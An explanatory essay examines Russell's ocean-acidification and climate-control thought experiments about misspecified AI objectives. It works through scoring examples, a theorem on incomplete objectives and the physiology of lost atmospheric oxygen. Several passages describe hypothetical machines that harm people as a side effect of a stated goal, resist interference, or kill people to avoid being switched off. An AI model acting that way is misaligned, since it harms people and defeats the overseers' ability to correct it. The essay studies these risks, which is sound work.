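# Climate and ocean-acidification fixes as examples in AI alignment writing

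## What the stories are and what they are used for

Writers who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) often explain the danger with a short story in which people ask a very capable machine to repair the oceans or the climate, and it does so in a way that harms humanity. These stories appear in writing on AI alignment, the effort to build systems that pursue what people actually want. Two of the main versions come from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a widely used AI textbook.

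In the ocean story, people ask a machine to reverse ocean acidification. It finds a chemical reaction that does this very efficiently but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people die slowly over several hours. Russell told it this way in *What is AI?* (2022), a World Economic Forum video interview.

In the climate-control story, people want a machine to bring carbon dioxide back to its preindustrial level. The machine works out that the easiest way is to get rid of the people. Wells, in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity's downfall?*, quotes the story from Russell's interview with BBC Radio 4.

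Other writers have their own versions. Yoshua Bengio, another prominent AI researcher, tells one in which the machine designs a virus. These stories are all invented, so what they can establish depends on the purpose they are used for, and writers use them for quite different purposes.

### Why the oceans are becoming more acidic

Both of Russell's requests concern the same gas. Air and sea exchange carbon dioxide and tend towards a balance, so when there is more of it in the air, more moves into the water, as the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *What is ocean alkalinity?* explains. There it reacts with the water to make carbonic acid, a step that settles within about a minute according to Skeptical Science, a website on climate research. Some of that acid then splits into bicarbonate and free hydrogen ions. Acidity is a measure of free hydrogen ions, so more carbon dioxide in the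 air means more acidic seawater. (Seawater is still slightly alkaline. "Acidification" describes the direction of the change.)

The trouble for sea life comes mostly from a knock-on effect. RealClimate (2005), a site where climate scientists write for the public, gives the overall reaction:

CO₂ + CO₃²⁻ + H₂O ⇌ 2 HCO₃⁻

Extra carbon dioxide on the left pushes the reaction to the right, which uses up carbonate (CO₃²⁻). The two concentrations are almost inversely proportional, so doubling the dissolved carbon dioxide would roughly halve the carbonate. Corals build their limestone from calcium and carbonate, and now have less carbonate to use. The US National Academies list shellfish and corals among the organisms that appear sensitive to the change, and trace the effects to fisheries, fish farms and tourism in coastal towns.

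So the request in the ocean story is sensible. It also overlaps with the request in the climate-control story, since removing carbon dioxide from the air to help the climate may ease acidification too, as the National Academies point out. Oxygen gas takes no part in the reactions above, so the oxygen in the ocean story disappears only because of the method the machine picks.

### From a request to an objective

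A person asked to "fix the oceans" understands that other things matter too. In the World Economic Forum interview, Russell compares this to sending someone for a cup of coffee. You do not mean that they should make coffee their life's mission, or kill everyone else in Starbucks to get served before closing time. They weigh the coffee against everything else the two of you care about. Because of how its makers built it, the machine in the stories does not do this.

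An objective is what people set a machine to achieve, and the machine uses it to rank the outcomes of its possible actions. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, uses "standard model" for the practice of building machines that pursue a fixed, fully stated objective. He traces the idea to Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and take the end as given. In the seventeenth century, Antoine Arnauld added uncertainty: an agent weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and takes the action with the highest total. Modern AI systems pursue fixed objectives in several ways. A route planner receives a goal and a quantity to minimise, such as distance, and finds the sequence of steps that reaches the goal with the lowest total. A reinforcement learning system receives numerical rewards and learns by trial and error which behaviour yields the most reward on average, with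 later rewards counting for less.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the objective awards 100 points for fully repairing the oceans' seawater and none otherwise. Spreading crushed alkaline rock has a 60 per cent chance of working, so its expected score is 60. The reaction that uses up the oxygen has a 95 per cent chance, so its expected score is 95. A standard-model machine picks the reaction, because the objective takes no points off for the people who die.

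That objective is misspecified, meaning that it leaves out or misstates something its designers care about. Quanta Magazine gives two everyday examples from driverless cars. People say they want such a car to avoid collisions, but a car that is careful enough about collisions drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick, because the objective left out comfort. Dorsa Sadigh, an AI scientist at Stanford, told the magazine that she had often been stuck behind a driverless car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind. In this case the objective included collisions but misstated which ones matter, since nobody minds hitting a plastic bag.

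The standard model still works well where people can write down everything that matters, as in chess or Go, where the only goal is to win. Russell thinks there is very little chance of doing the same for the real world. He also thinks the danger grows with the machine's ability, because a very capable machine with a bad objective can find and carry out methods that its makers never considered, while a weak one is only a nuisance. On his account, catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and people who cannot state their preferences completely and correctly, even if the machine never becomes conscious or develops goals of its own.

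The MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener raised this worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He warned that if machines act too fast for anyone to step in, we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His examples included the sorcerer's apprentice and a bottle factory that runs at maximum output until unsaleable bottles bankrupt its owner. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, used the apprentice too, and added King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. In the version Schneier tells in *AIs as Modern Genies*, Midas's bread, wine and daughter all turn to gold. Russell wrote that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports that Russell has since expressed regret that his own 1994 textbook missed "the King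 Midas problem".

### Illustration, premise or forecast

Stories like the ocean story and the climate-control story can be used for three different purposes, so it isn't obvious what would count against them, though people argue as if it were.

A story can illustrate a claim that rests on other grounds, making the claim easier to take in. Wells presents the climate-control story this way, as something Russell imagined "to illustrate his point". One way to check is to remove the story and see whether the argument still holds. Russell more or less does this in a short paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, which makes his case against the standard model without either story. He argues that people can seldom state their objectives completely, and that a capable machine with a fixed objective will take steps to secure it, including gathering resources and resisting interference.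 His main example is social media, where algorithms that maximise clicks learn to make their users more predictable. A footnote mentions the climate, but as the harm done rather than the problem a machine is asked to fix, citing Danny Hillis's comparison of uncontrollable AI with fossil-fuel companies that maximise profit at the expense of humanity's future.

A story can also be a premise that the argument needs. For example, the ocean story is a counterexample to the claim that a machine which faithfully carries out a harmless-sounding request cannot do serious damage. This one story is enough to refute the claim, but only if a machine could have such an objective, could find such a method, and would go through with it. Russell uses the story in roughly this way in the World Economic Forum interview. He extends it to answer the suggestion that programmers should just specify the objective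 more carefully, so his argument there partly depends on it.

Or the teller may be forecasting that something like this will happen, or probably will. This is by far the most demanding use, because it isn't enough to show that the story is possible. The teller also has to explain who would build the machine, why its builders would give it so much power, and why nobody would stop it in time.

The three are easy to confuse, partly because the story can be worded the same way in each. Quanta Magazine handles the difference well in discussing a related story, posed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2003, in which a superintelligent robot with the goal of making paper clips turns the whole world into a paper clip factory. The magazine calls this a thought experiment that illustrates the problem, and concedes that readers may dismiss it as a worry for the far-off future. It then turns to YouTube,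 whose recommendation system aimed to maximise viewing time and seemed to do so by suggesting more and more extreme videos. The YouTube example is the right sort of evidence that misspecified objectives will cause trouble in practice, but it is much weaker evidence that the trouble will ever be fatal to everyone.

Critics can also misjudge what an objection refutes, because a story may serve as a forecast, a premise or an illustration. A chemist who proves that no catalyst could do what Russell describes has refuted a forecast about that catalyst. If the story was a premise, the writer now needs another method with a similar harmful side effect. If it was an illustration, the argument is mostly unaffected. The objection that no government would hand the oceans over to a single machine applies only to the forecast. But if a machine able to re-engineer the oceans would necessarily act on what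 people meant, that would undermine the general claim, however the story was used.

Writers who use these stories sometimes reply to critics that the story was only an illustration. The reply is often fair, but an illustration does not support the claim it illustrates. A writer who makes this reply therefore cannot also offer the suffocated planet as a reason to believe that the standard model is dangerous. The reasons have to come from the general argument or from real cases like YouTube's.

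### Four parts for comparing versions

The stories vary a good deal, but every version has a request (what people ask for), a means (how the machine fulfils it), a harm, and a lesson that the teller draws. Older tales fit this pattern too. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", which Wiener retells, a man uses a magic talisman to wish for £200. His son dies in the machinery at work, and the company sends £200 as consolation.

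| Story | Request | Means | Harm | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Monkey's Paw" | £200 | A fatal accident, for which the company pays | The son's death | Magic is literal-minded |
| Ocean story | Undo ocean acidification | A reaction that consumes oxygen | People suffocate | A fixed objective has to include everything people care about |
| Climate-control story | Return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels | Getting rid of people | The end of humanity | A machine with the wrong objective is in effect an enemy |

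The means and the harm need separate columns because the relation between them varies. In the climate-control story, getting rid of people is itself the means. In the ocean story, the suffocation is a side effect of the chosen method and does not help achieve the objective. Another reaction might have cleaned up the water just as well without affecting the air.

The last column matters most for judging retellings, because a retelling is faithful if it keeps the lesson, even if details change. A version with half the oxygen instead of a quarter, or engineered plankton instead of the catalyst, is still faithful. A version in which the machine comes to hate humanity loses the lesson, even if it keeps the acid oceans and the dead population, because in Russell's stories the machine pursues an objective that people gave it. Russell told the World Economic Forum that machines becoming conscious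 and deciding to kill us out of hatred is "not really on the cards".

This test depends on stating the lesson precisely. If the lesson is just that AI is dangerous, every retelling passes, including the one with the hateful machine. Russell's two lessons share a more precise point, which is that a capable machine pursuing exactly the objective people gave it can do them terrible harm, because that objective is not all they care about. Some retellings show the machine obeying and everyone dying but leave out what was wrong with the instruction. These are the hard cases, because we have to judge how much a reader could work out unaided.

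## The ocean-acidification story and the omitted variable

The ocean story appears in Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers about keeping control of machines more capable than people. Russell had already made the underlying argument, without the ocean example, in *Of myths and moonshine*, a 2014 comment on the discussion site Edge. There he considers a system that optimises a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. Such a system, he writes, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may get a very bad result.

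An omitted variable is something people value that the objective does not mention, so the machine gives it no weight. An objective that omits oxygen does not reward a machine for destroying it, but it does not penalize the loss either, so the machine will use up part of the atmosphere if doing so improves its score even slightly.

### Russell's tellings

In the book, the story answers an objection. Russell has just described the damage that social media algorithms did while maximising advertising revenue, and a reader might reply that the goal was the problem, since chasing ad revenue is ignoble. So he offers two plainly noble goals. One is to cure cancer, ideally as quickly as possible, because someone dies of it every 3.5 seconds. The machine reads the whole biomedical literature within hours and comes up with millions of untested compounds. To run the trials as fast as it can, it gives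 tumours to every living person within weeks.

In the other story, the machine's goal is to counter the rapid acidification of the oceans. It develops a catalyst for an extremely fast reaction between ocean and atmosphere, which restores the seawater's pH. The reaction also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air, "leaving us to asphyxiate slowly and painfully". Russell ends both stories with the word "Oops".

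He tells them as a pair, but the harm enters them differently. Imagine that everyone had moved into sealed shelters with their own air supply before the machines started work. The ocean machine would run exactly the same reaction and get exactly the same score. The cancer machine would have to break into the shelters, because it needs bodies to test its compounds on. In the ocean story, then, the deaths are only a side effect. (The loss of the oxygen does help to achieve the objective, since the reaction consumes it. The suffocation doesn't.)

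Russell draws the same lesson from both. He writes that with a little practice, you can learn to see how almost any fixed objective might lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes, and that one of the most common patterns is leaving out something you care about. The machine then often finds a solution that is optimal for its objective but pushes the omitted thing to an extreme. In his example, a passenger tells a driverless car to get to the airport as fast as possible. If the car took this literally, it would reach 180 miles an hour and the passenger would go to prison.

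When Russell retold the ocean story to the World Economic Forum, he kept the request, the catalytic reaction and the quarter of the oxygen. In GoTranscript's transcript of the interview, *Stuart Russell on AI's Future*, death takes several hours, and Russell adds a cautious "apparently" to the claim that the missing oxygen would kill us. The bigger change is in the story's purpose. It now follows the comparison with fetching coffee instead of a complaint about ignoble goals, and Russell blames current algorithms, which "require us to specify everything in the objective". He then discusses the fish and the seaweed, followed by machines that know their objective is incomplete.

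The book passage attributes the mistake to what people left out, while the interview attributes more of it to the machine, which treats whatever they left out as worthless. Russell would accept both as descriptions of the same failure, but they suggest different fixes. Someone who has read only the book passage might conclude that the answer is to write better objectives, a conclusion Russell tries to prevent in the interview.

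By December 2025 he was describing a different atmospheric disaster. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) suggests that a superintelligent system might control physics in ways people don't understand. It might, for example, draw all the heat out of the atmosphere, freezing everyone to death in 20 minutes, perhaps because people might try to switch it off. Nobody asks the system for anything in this example, so it doesn't show the danger of leaving something out of a request. It illustrates how hard it is to foresee what a much more capable machine could do. Conflating it with the ocean story would misrepresent that story's side effect as an attack.

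### Two ways to restore the same pH

The following numbers, all invented here, show the effect of the missing weight. Suppose two methods would both certainly restore the oceans to the same pH. Spreading crushed rock takes 20 years and leaves the air alone. The catalyst takes one year and uses up 25 per cent of the world's oxygen. The objective awards 100 points for the restored pH and subtracts one point for each year of waiting, but nothing for lost oxygen. The rock therefore scores 80 and the catalyst 99, so the machine picks the catalyst.

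If the objective also subtracts w points for each percentage point of oxygen lost, the catalyst scores 99 − 25w, which falls below the rock's 80 only if w is greater than 0.76. At a weight of 0.5, the catalyst still wins by 86.5 to 80. People would therefore suffocate even if the objective included oxygen but gave it too little weight.

Finally, add another catalyst, which takes half a year and affects only the seawater.

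| Method | Years | Oxygen lost | Score, oxygen weight 0 | Score, oxygen weight 0.5 | Score, oxygen weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crushed rock | 20 | None | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Oxygen-consuming catalyst | 1 | 25% | 99 | 86.5 | 74 |
| Seawater-only catalyst | 0.5 | None | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

The seawater-only catalyst wins at every weight on oxygen, including zero. The objective still leaves out oxygen, but everyone lives because the best way to achieve the stated goal happens to leave the air alone. The omission does damage only if the omitted good competes with the stated one, so that a machine can score higher by sacrificing some of the omitted good.

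If the seawater-only catalyst took exactly one year, the two catalysts would tie at 99 when oxygen has no weight, and nothing in the objective would favour the one that lets people breathe. Any positive weight on oxygen would break the tie. The weight a good needs depends on how much the machine could gain by sacrificing it. When the gain is large, the weight must be large enough to offset it, so people have to get the number roughly right, which is harder than remembering to include oxygen in the objective.

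An objective can also go badly wrong when nothing is missing from it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) contains a theorem about objectives that give a small reward for an instrumental goal, which is worth pursuing only because it helps to achieve something else. In the paper's main example, reaching the real goal earns a large reward M, but the machine must then spend a very long time in a state with no reward. The faulty objective differs from the correct one only in that it also gives a reward of M/20 for each step spent at the instrumental goal. If M is 1,000, a machine that stays at the instrumental goal gets 50 points per step. A machine that reaches the real goal gets 1,000 points once and then, if it spends 10,000 steps in the unrewarding state, averages about a tenth of a point per step. The best policy under the faulty objective is therefore never to try for the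 real goal.

For the oceans, this would be like adding a small bonus for every day the rock-spreading ships are at sea. The machine might then keep the ships at sea forever instead of finishing the job, even though the objective includes everything anyone wanted and gives by far the largest reward for finishing. Omission is a common way to get an objective wrong, as Russell says, but listing everything that matters would not be enough to get it right.

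### A theorem about incomplete objectives

In the example above, whether oxygen competed with speed depended on which methods existed. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) build a model in which everything people value competes with everything else, and work out what follows.

Their model describes the state of the world, s, by L numbers called attributes. Each attribute measures something a person values, and the person's utility, U(s), rises whenever any attribute rises. The constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits the attributes like a shared budget, because C also rises with every attribute. While C(s) is below 0, one attribute can rise without another falling. Once C(s) reaches 0, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

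The person can change the world only through a robot. The robot's objective covers only J of the L attributes, and it too rises as any of those J attributes rises. The robot keeps raising its score as long as it can. Its only connection to the person's utility is the objective it received.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the robot's objective ends up at its floor. Suppose one of these attributes finished above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed budget on an attribute in its objective. Its score would rise, so the state was not final. Russell said in 2014 that this often happens, and the shared budget is why Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can say it always does.

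Reaching the floor need not be terrible, since the floor might be quite comfortable. Their main theorem deals with the cases where it isn't. It guarantees that the robot will eventually bring the person's utility down to any given level or below, however low that level is and whichever attributes the objective covers, if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.) Second, at least one unmentioned attribute must have a low enough floor. Conversely, if the compactness condition fails, a robot could pursue some incomplete objective to the limit without doing this kind of damage.

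Diminishing returns are usually enough to satisfy the compactness condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility a person gains from it per unit of budget, or (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ). The condition holds if sensitivity never rises as an attribute grows and eventually shrinks towards zero, given some further assumptions about the form of U and C. The robot keeps increasing the attributes its objective covers long after the person has stopped caring about the difference, and it does so by reducing other attributes, which matter more as they run short.

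They illustrate this with a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to no more than 100. The objective covers only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, which reaches that limit and gives a total of 16. As the system shifts effort towards revenue and engagement, the total at first rises, reaching its maximum of 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the objective is still rising at that point, so the system continues. If no attribute can go below zero, it ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.1, which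 is lower than the starting total.

Someone who checked this system halfway through would have correctly called it a success, because pursuing the incomplete objective had done only good up to that point. The harm came from continuing, so a good early record is poor evidence that an objective is safe to pursue to the end.

The compactness condition also helps to explain why some omissions are harmless even when resources are scarce. Suppose you have two bank accounts and ask a machine to maximise the balance in one of them. It empties the other account, as you would expect from the theorem about floors, but you lose nothing because a pound is worth the same in either account. The condition fails here because you can push the world as far as you like in one direction without making it undesirable. Oxygen and seawater are different, because no improvement in the oceans, however large, would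 make up for the lost oxygen.

### How well the theorem fits the oceans

The theorem supports Russell's general claim better than it supports his story. The extreme value for oxygen would be none at all, but the catalyst stops after using a quarter of it, because the pH is then back where it should be and the objective gives no reward for going further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot never stops, because its objective always rewards a little more. The ocean story illustrates an objective that gives oxygen zero weight, and the resulting damage depends on how much oxygen the reaction happens to need. If it had needed a thousandth of the oxygen instead of a quarter, the same machine with the same objective might have been a great success.

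It is easy to write an ocean objective that can never be completed. People might ask the machine to restore the pH with as much certainty as possible and keep it there for as long as possible. Another monitoring station or stockpile of catalyst would always add a little certainty, so the machine can always use more resources, and the theorem starts to apply.

Under an objective like that, the suffocation would help achieve the goal and would no longer be just a side effect. Carbon dioxide from human activity acidified the water, so the water would be more likely to stay clean without people. People would still have left something out of the objective, but a fast method that spared the air would not be enough to save them, because their deaths would still help achieve it. That makes the lesson much closer to that of the climate-control story.

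The theorem also assumes that all attributes compete for a shared budget. In the ocean story, the catalyst creates the competition between clean water and breathable air; ordinary ocean chemistry doesn't force people to choose between them. The assumption seems fair for a machine rearranging the world on a planetary scale, since most of what people value takes up some land, energy or material. It is often false for smaller jobs. For example, a route planner that doesn't account for music can't reach the airport sooner by making the song on the radio worse.

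In Mindscape's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, a podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Russell gives a real case in which the competition is clear. He too compares AI with the fossil fuel industry, which he treats as an algorithm with replaceable human components that is destroying the world while "we are unable to stop it". Cutting emissions costs money, so protecting the climate competes with the industry's profits. The example suits this subject because the industry's carbon dioxide also acidifies the oceans.

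Carroll replied that the fossil fuel industry hardly counts as superintelligent. That is true but does little to weaken the argument, because the example is meant to show that an optimiser can cause global damage through neglect, and it is hardly reassuring if this takes no great intelligence. A better reason for caution is that an industry fits the model only loosely. Oil companies employ people who know about the damage, and they face taxes, lawsuits and public anger, all of which give them some reason to consider what profits leave out. The case is therefore good evidence that omitted goods suffer, but much weaker evidence about whether they would fall to their lowest possible level.

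### Whether the catalyst is the real problem

A different worry about the story comes from the Edge discussion in which Russell first made his claim. In *The Myth Of AI*, the essay that Russell and others were answering, the computer scientist Lanier (2014) argued that talk of dangerous algorithms distracts from dangerous devices. He imagined someone inventing a cheap 3D-printed drone that can assassinate people. He thought it made little difference whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI system sent the drones out, because "the part that causes the problem is the actuator", the part that acts on the physical world. Society has to stop such drones from spreading either way.

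Lanier's point has some force in the ocean story, where the actuator is the catalyst. A substance that could remove a quarter of the world's oxygen would be dangerous in anyone's hands. In Russell's passage, the machine develops the catalyst and in the next sentence the oxygen is gone. Russell doesn't say who manufactured the catalyst, who released it, or whether anyone tested it in a tank first. Strict control over what goes into the sea would prevent this particular disaster, however badly people had written the objective.

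But the comparison with the drones fails in two ways. A government knows to ban assassination drones because their purpose is obvious, but nobody could have banned the catalyst in advance because it did not exist until the machine searched for a fast reaction. Also, in both of Lanier's scenarios somebody or something intends to kill people, while in Russell's nobody does. The machine proposes the catalyst as a solution to a legitimate problem, with figures showing that it works, so the people in charge of the actuator would have every reason to approve it unless they asked about its effect on the atmosphere. Controlling actuators and worrying about objectives are both reasonable, and the ocean story gives some support to each.

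### When leaving something out is harmless

People leave nearly everything out of their instructions to machines, and usually nothing terrible happens. In the Mindscape interview, Russell places a thermostat at the simple end of the same continuum as humans. Its objective includes only temperature, with no weight for oxygen. It is safe because it can only switch the heat on or off, and neither action lets it sacrifice the air for a better temperature. The same objective becomes dangerous in a machine that can invent new chemistry.

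However, a more capable machine does not necessarily do more harm to goods left out of its objective. Suppose a machine knows 1,000 ways to restore the oceans' pH, ten of which would use up a fatal amount of oxygen, and it picks the fastest. If oxygen use is unrelated to speed, there is a one in a hundred chance that the fastest method is one of those ten. If using oxygen is what makes a reaction fast, so that those ten are the fastest, the machine is certain to pick one of them. The better a machine is at finding the fastest method, the more it matters whether the fastest methods are harmful.

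Omissions are also harmless if the machine leaves unmentioned things as it found them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that when every unmentioned attribute stays fixed, any gain in the score of a suitably chosen incomplete objective is also a gain for the person. Such a rule would exclude the catalyst even if nobody thought of oxygen. They admit that the rule is hard to implement, because the robot would have to avoid disturbing a large and unknown set of things. Restoring the oceans would itself disturb many of them, since the purpose is to change which organisms can thrive there. In *If We Succeed*, Russell reports a related result, that machines uncertain about what people want will generally avoid changing things of unknown value.

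Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who can replace the robot's objective, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. If the robot might do unlimited damage between checks, the best guarantee the person can get is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing. The person can do better if the robot wastes no resources, so that it gives up a good the objective omits only to get more of one it includes. The person can then keep updating the objective to list whatever currently has the highest sensitivity, and each small step is an improvement, provided the world changes slowly compared with the time people take to react.

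The speed of Russell's catalyst therefore matters more than it seems to. If the reaction took a century to consume a quarter of the oxygen, it would remove about 0.25% of the original amount each year, and people would have decades to notice, object and change the objective, as long as the machine let them. In the story, the reaction ends before anyone can do this. Russell draws a similar contrast with driverless cars in *Human Compatible*. Their failures mostly have local effects and can show up in simulators or during millions of miles of test driving. He writes that there are "no simulators and no do-overs" for a superintelligent system with global effects.

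All of this makes the danger narrower than a quick reading of the story suggests. An omission is fatal only when a machine has a wide choice of methods, gains something by sacrificing what people left out, and acts faster than they can correct it. But omitted goods are not safe just because they do not compete with the objective. In the example of the 1,000 methods, oxygen had no connection with speed, yet there was still a one per cent chance of suffocating everyone. Oxygen is only one of the things people need. If there were 100 of them, each missing from the objective and each with an independent one per cent chance of being destroyed, the chance that the chosen method spared them all would be 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent.

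## Whether losing a quarter of the oxygen would kill everyone

Losing a quarter of the world's oxygen would not kill everyone. People at sea level would get roughly as much oxygen as people in Mexico City do now, and most of them would be fine. Many others would die, mainly people who are already ill, and some mountain towns would become uninhabitable. The ocean story's chemistry is less plausible than its physiology, because the best-known reaction between sea and air that could use up so much oxygen would make the oceans far more acidic.

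### What people would be breathing

Lungs respond to the partial pressure of oxygen, the part of the air pressure that oxygen supplies. At sea level it is about 21.2 kilopascals (kPa), and three quarters of that is 15.9. *Work in Hypoxic Conditions* (Küpper, Milledge and colleagues, 2011), a consensus statement by the international mountaineering federation's doctors, lists the partial pressure for each altitude. It is 16.6 kPa at 2,000 metres and 15.6 at 2,500, which puts 15.9 at about 2,350 metres. Mexico City is slightly lower, at about 2,240 metres, and Bogotá is higher, at about 2,600.

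Air travel is a better comparison, because people in those cities have had time to adjust, whereas Russell's catalyst acts quickly. Airlines normally keep cabin air at the equivalent of 2,400 metres or lower, so a passenger can go from sea-level air to something close to the air in the story soon after take-off. On a long flight, the passenger breathes that air for several hours, which is how long everyone takes to die in Russell's story.

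There is also evidence from workplaces. Companies lower the oxygen in some server rooms, warehouses and archives to prevent fires, according to DGUV, the German accident insurers' association. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *A health risk assessment of working in hypoxic atmospheres*, considers anything above 15 per cent safe for most healthy, fit people. Küpper and colleagues accept levels down to 13 per cent for limited periods. The air in the story is equivalent to 15.7 per cent oxygen at normal pressure.

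University of Munich researchers followed such workers for a year in *Health effects on workers in Oxygen-reduced atmosphere for fire prevention*, a DGUV project. About a third of them worked at between 13 and 15 per cent oxygen. Overall the workers had no more illness than colleagues who breathed ordinary air, although those doing physical work below 15 per cent more often reported breathlessness and palpitations. Fifteen people had to leave the rooms temporarily, mostly because of dizziness. But almost 95 per cent of the workers averaged less than an hour per visit, so the study is weak evidence about people who can never take a break from low oxygen. The residents of Bogotá are better evidence for that.

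Some safety rules look much stricter. *Hybrid Communication Architecture and Flexible Multi-Parameter Sensing Modules for Mine Rescue* cites standards that class a workplace as oxygen-deficient below 19.5 per cent oxygen and require breathing protection. This makes sense in a mine, where a small drop may be the start of a large one. The limit is far too strict to mark the point of actual harm, since people living above about 600 metres get less oxygen from each breath than air with 19.5 per cent oxygen provides at sea level.

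### Who would be in danger

People with lung disease would suffer first. *Impacts of Changes in Atmospheric O2 on Human Physiology* (Keeling, Powell and colleagues, 2021) reviews a study in which emphysema patients living at 2,133 metres died at an average age of 68.1, two years younger than those at 1,372 metres. In another study, patients with chronic lung disease needed extra oxygen at about 2,100 metres. The oxygen loss in the story would put every such patient at sea level in a similar position at once, and hospitals would not have nearly enough oxygen for them all.

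Newborns would be at risk too. Birth weight falls by about 100 grams for every kilometre of altitude, so babies born at sea level might weigh around 235 grams less. Low birth weight is associated with higher mortality in infancy and later in life. Across billions of people, even small increases in risk could cause millions of deaths, though over years rather than hours.

People who live at high altitude already have less oxygen, and they would lose a quarter of that. The last column below gives the altitude that today has the same oxygen pressure as they would have after the loss, estimated from the figures in Küpper and colleagues.

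| Home altitude | Oxygen pressure now | After the loss | Equivalent altitude today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level | 21.2 kPa | 15.9 kPa | 2,350 m |
| 1,500 m | 17.7 kPa | 13.2 kPa | 3,800 m |
| 2,500 m | 15.6 kPa | 11.7 kPa | 4,700 m |
| 3,500 m | 13.7 kPa | 10.3 kPa | 5,700 m |

*The human physiological impact of global deoxygenation* (Martin, McKenna and Livina, 2016) reports that about 140 million people live above 2,500 metres. The highest permanent settlement on record was a Chilean mining village at 5,340 metres, now abandoned. If the air lost a quarter of its oxygen, people living at 3,500 metres would have less oxygen than those villagers did and would have to move down, though most would have time to do so.

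The exception might be La Rinconada, a Peruvian town of about 30,000 people at 5,100 metres. Its air would have about as much oxygen as the air slightly above 7,000 metres, where someone used to sea level can think properly for only three to five minutes. The townspeople are used to thin air and would last longer, but Russell's description could be nearly accurate there.

The comparison with altitude also leaves out the effect on fire. Mexico City's air is thin, but oxygen still makes up 21 per cent of it, so stoves light normally. In the story, the share would fall to 16.6 per cent, within the range companies use to prevent fires. Boilers, engines and power stations might run badly or not at all until engineers adapted them. It is hard to say how many people that would kill, but it could be more than would die from breathing the air.

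### How much oxygen would have to go

In healthy lungs at sea level, the oxygen pressure in the air sacs is about 13 kPa. *The experience of drowning* gives 4 to 5 kPa as the level at which healthy people who are breathing normally lose consciousness. Losing a quarter of the oxygen would lower the pressure in the air sacs to about 8 kPa, even if nobody breathed harder. Losing half would lower it to about 3 kPa, so people would have to breathe much harder to stay awake.

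Aviation doctors measure this danger by the time of useful consciousness, which is how long someone used to sea-level air has before becoming severely impaired. The figures from Küpper and colleagues, converted into losses of oxygen, are as follows.

| Share of oxygen lost | Equivalent oxygen level at normal pressure | Time of useful consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15.7% | No limit |
| 47% | 11.1% | No limit |
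| 50% | 10.4% | More than 30 minutes |
| 59% | 8.5% | 3–5 minutes |
| 76% | 5.0% | About 1 minute |

People can lose consciousness without dying, and no experiment has settled how long they would take to die. *Intermittent hypoxic stimulation promotes efficient expression of Hypoxia-inducible factor-1α* describes a preliminary test on rats, with only one animal at each of the lowest oxygen levels. The rat at 4 per cent oxygen died after six hours and the one at 6 per cent after a day, while those at 7 and 9 per cent lived for 12 days. This is thin evidence about humans, but it suggests that death within hours takes a much larger loss than a quarter. Some acclimatised climbers can also reach the top of Everest without bottled oxygen, although the oxygen pressure there is about 7 kPa, a third of the sea-level figure.

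A reasonable guess is that killing nearly everyone in the time Russell allows would take a loss of 60 to 80 per cent of the oxygen. One retelling changes "a quarter" to "most", which is about right physiologically. A smaller loss might still end humanity eventually. Martin and colleagues find no evidence that people could persist for more than a generation with half of today's oxygen. They also extend a curve fitted to recent measurements to forecast that oxygen might fall to that level in about 3,600 years. Keeling and colleagues reject the forecast because it ignores the limited supply of fossil fuel, but their objection doesn't affect the estimate of what people could survive.

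### Where the oxygen would go

Keeling and colleagues estimate that the atmosphere holds 37,125 petamoles (Pmol) of oxygen. A petamole is 10¹⁵ moles, the unit chemists use to count molecules. To remove a quarter of the oxygen, about 9,280 Pmol, the catalyst would need something for it to combine with. Oxidising all the world's vegetation and soils would use 435 Pmol, and burning all the fossil fuel that people might ever extract would use about 580. Together they would use less than 3 per cent of the oxygen, and both would release carbon dioxide, which would make the oceans more acidic.

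The amount of carbon dioxide that needs removing is also far too small to account for the loss. The fossil fuel in the same estimate contains about 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon, or 417 Pmol. The oceans cannot have absorbed more fossil carbon than that, and they have absorbed much less, since most of the fuel is still in the ground. Even if they had absorbed all of it, losing a quarter of the oxygen would mean using up 22 molecules of oxygen for every molecule of carbon dioxide removed. Textbooks usually put all the inorganic carbon dissolved in the oceans at around 38,000 billion tonnes (about 3,200 Pmol), and the lost oxygen would be almost three times that amount in moles.

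Removing carbon dioxide does not require oxygen, because the carbon in it is already fully oxidised. When plants take up carbon dioxide, they release oxygen.

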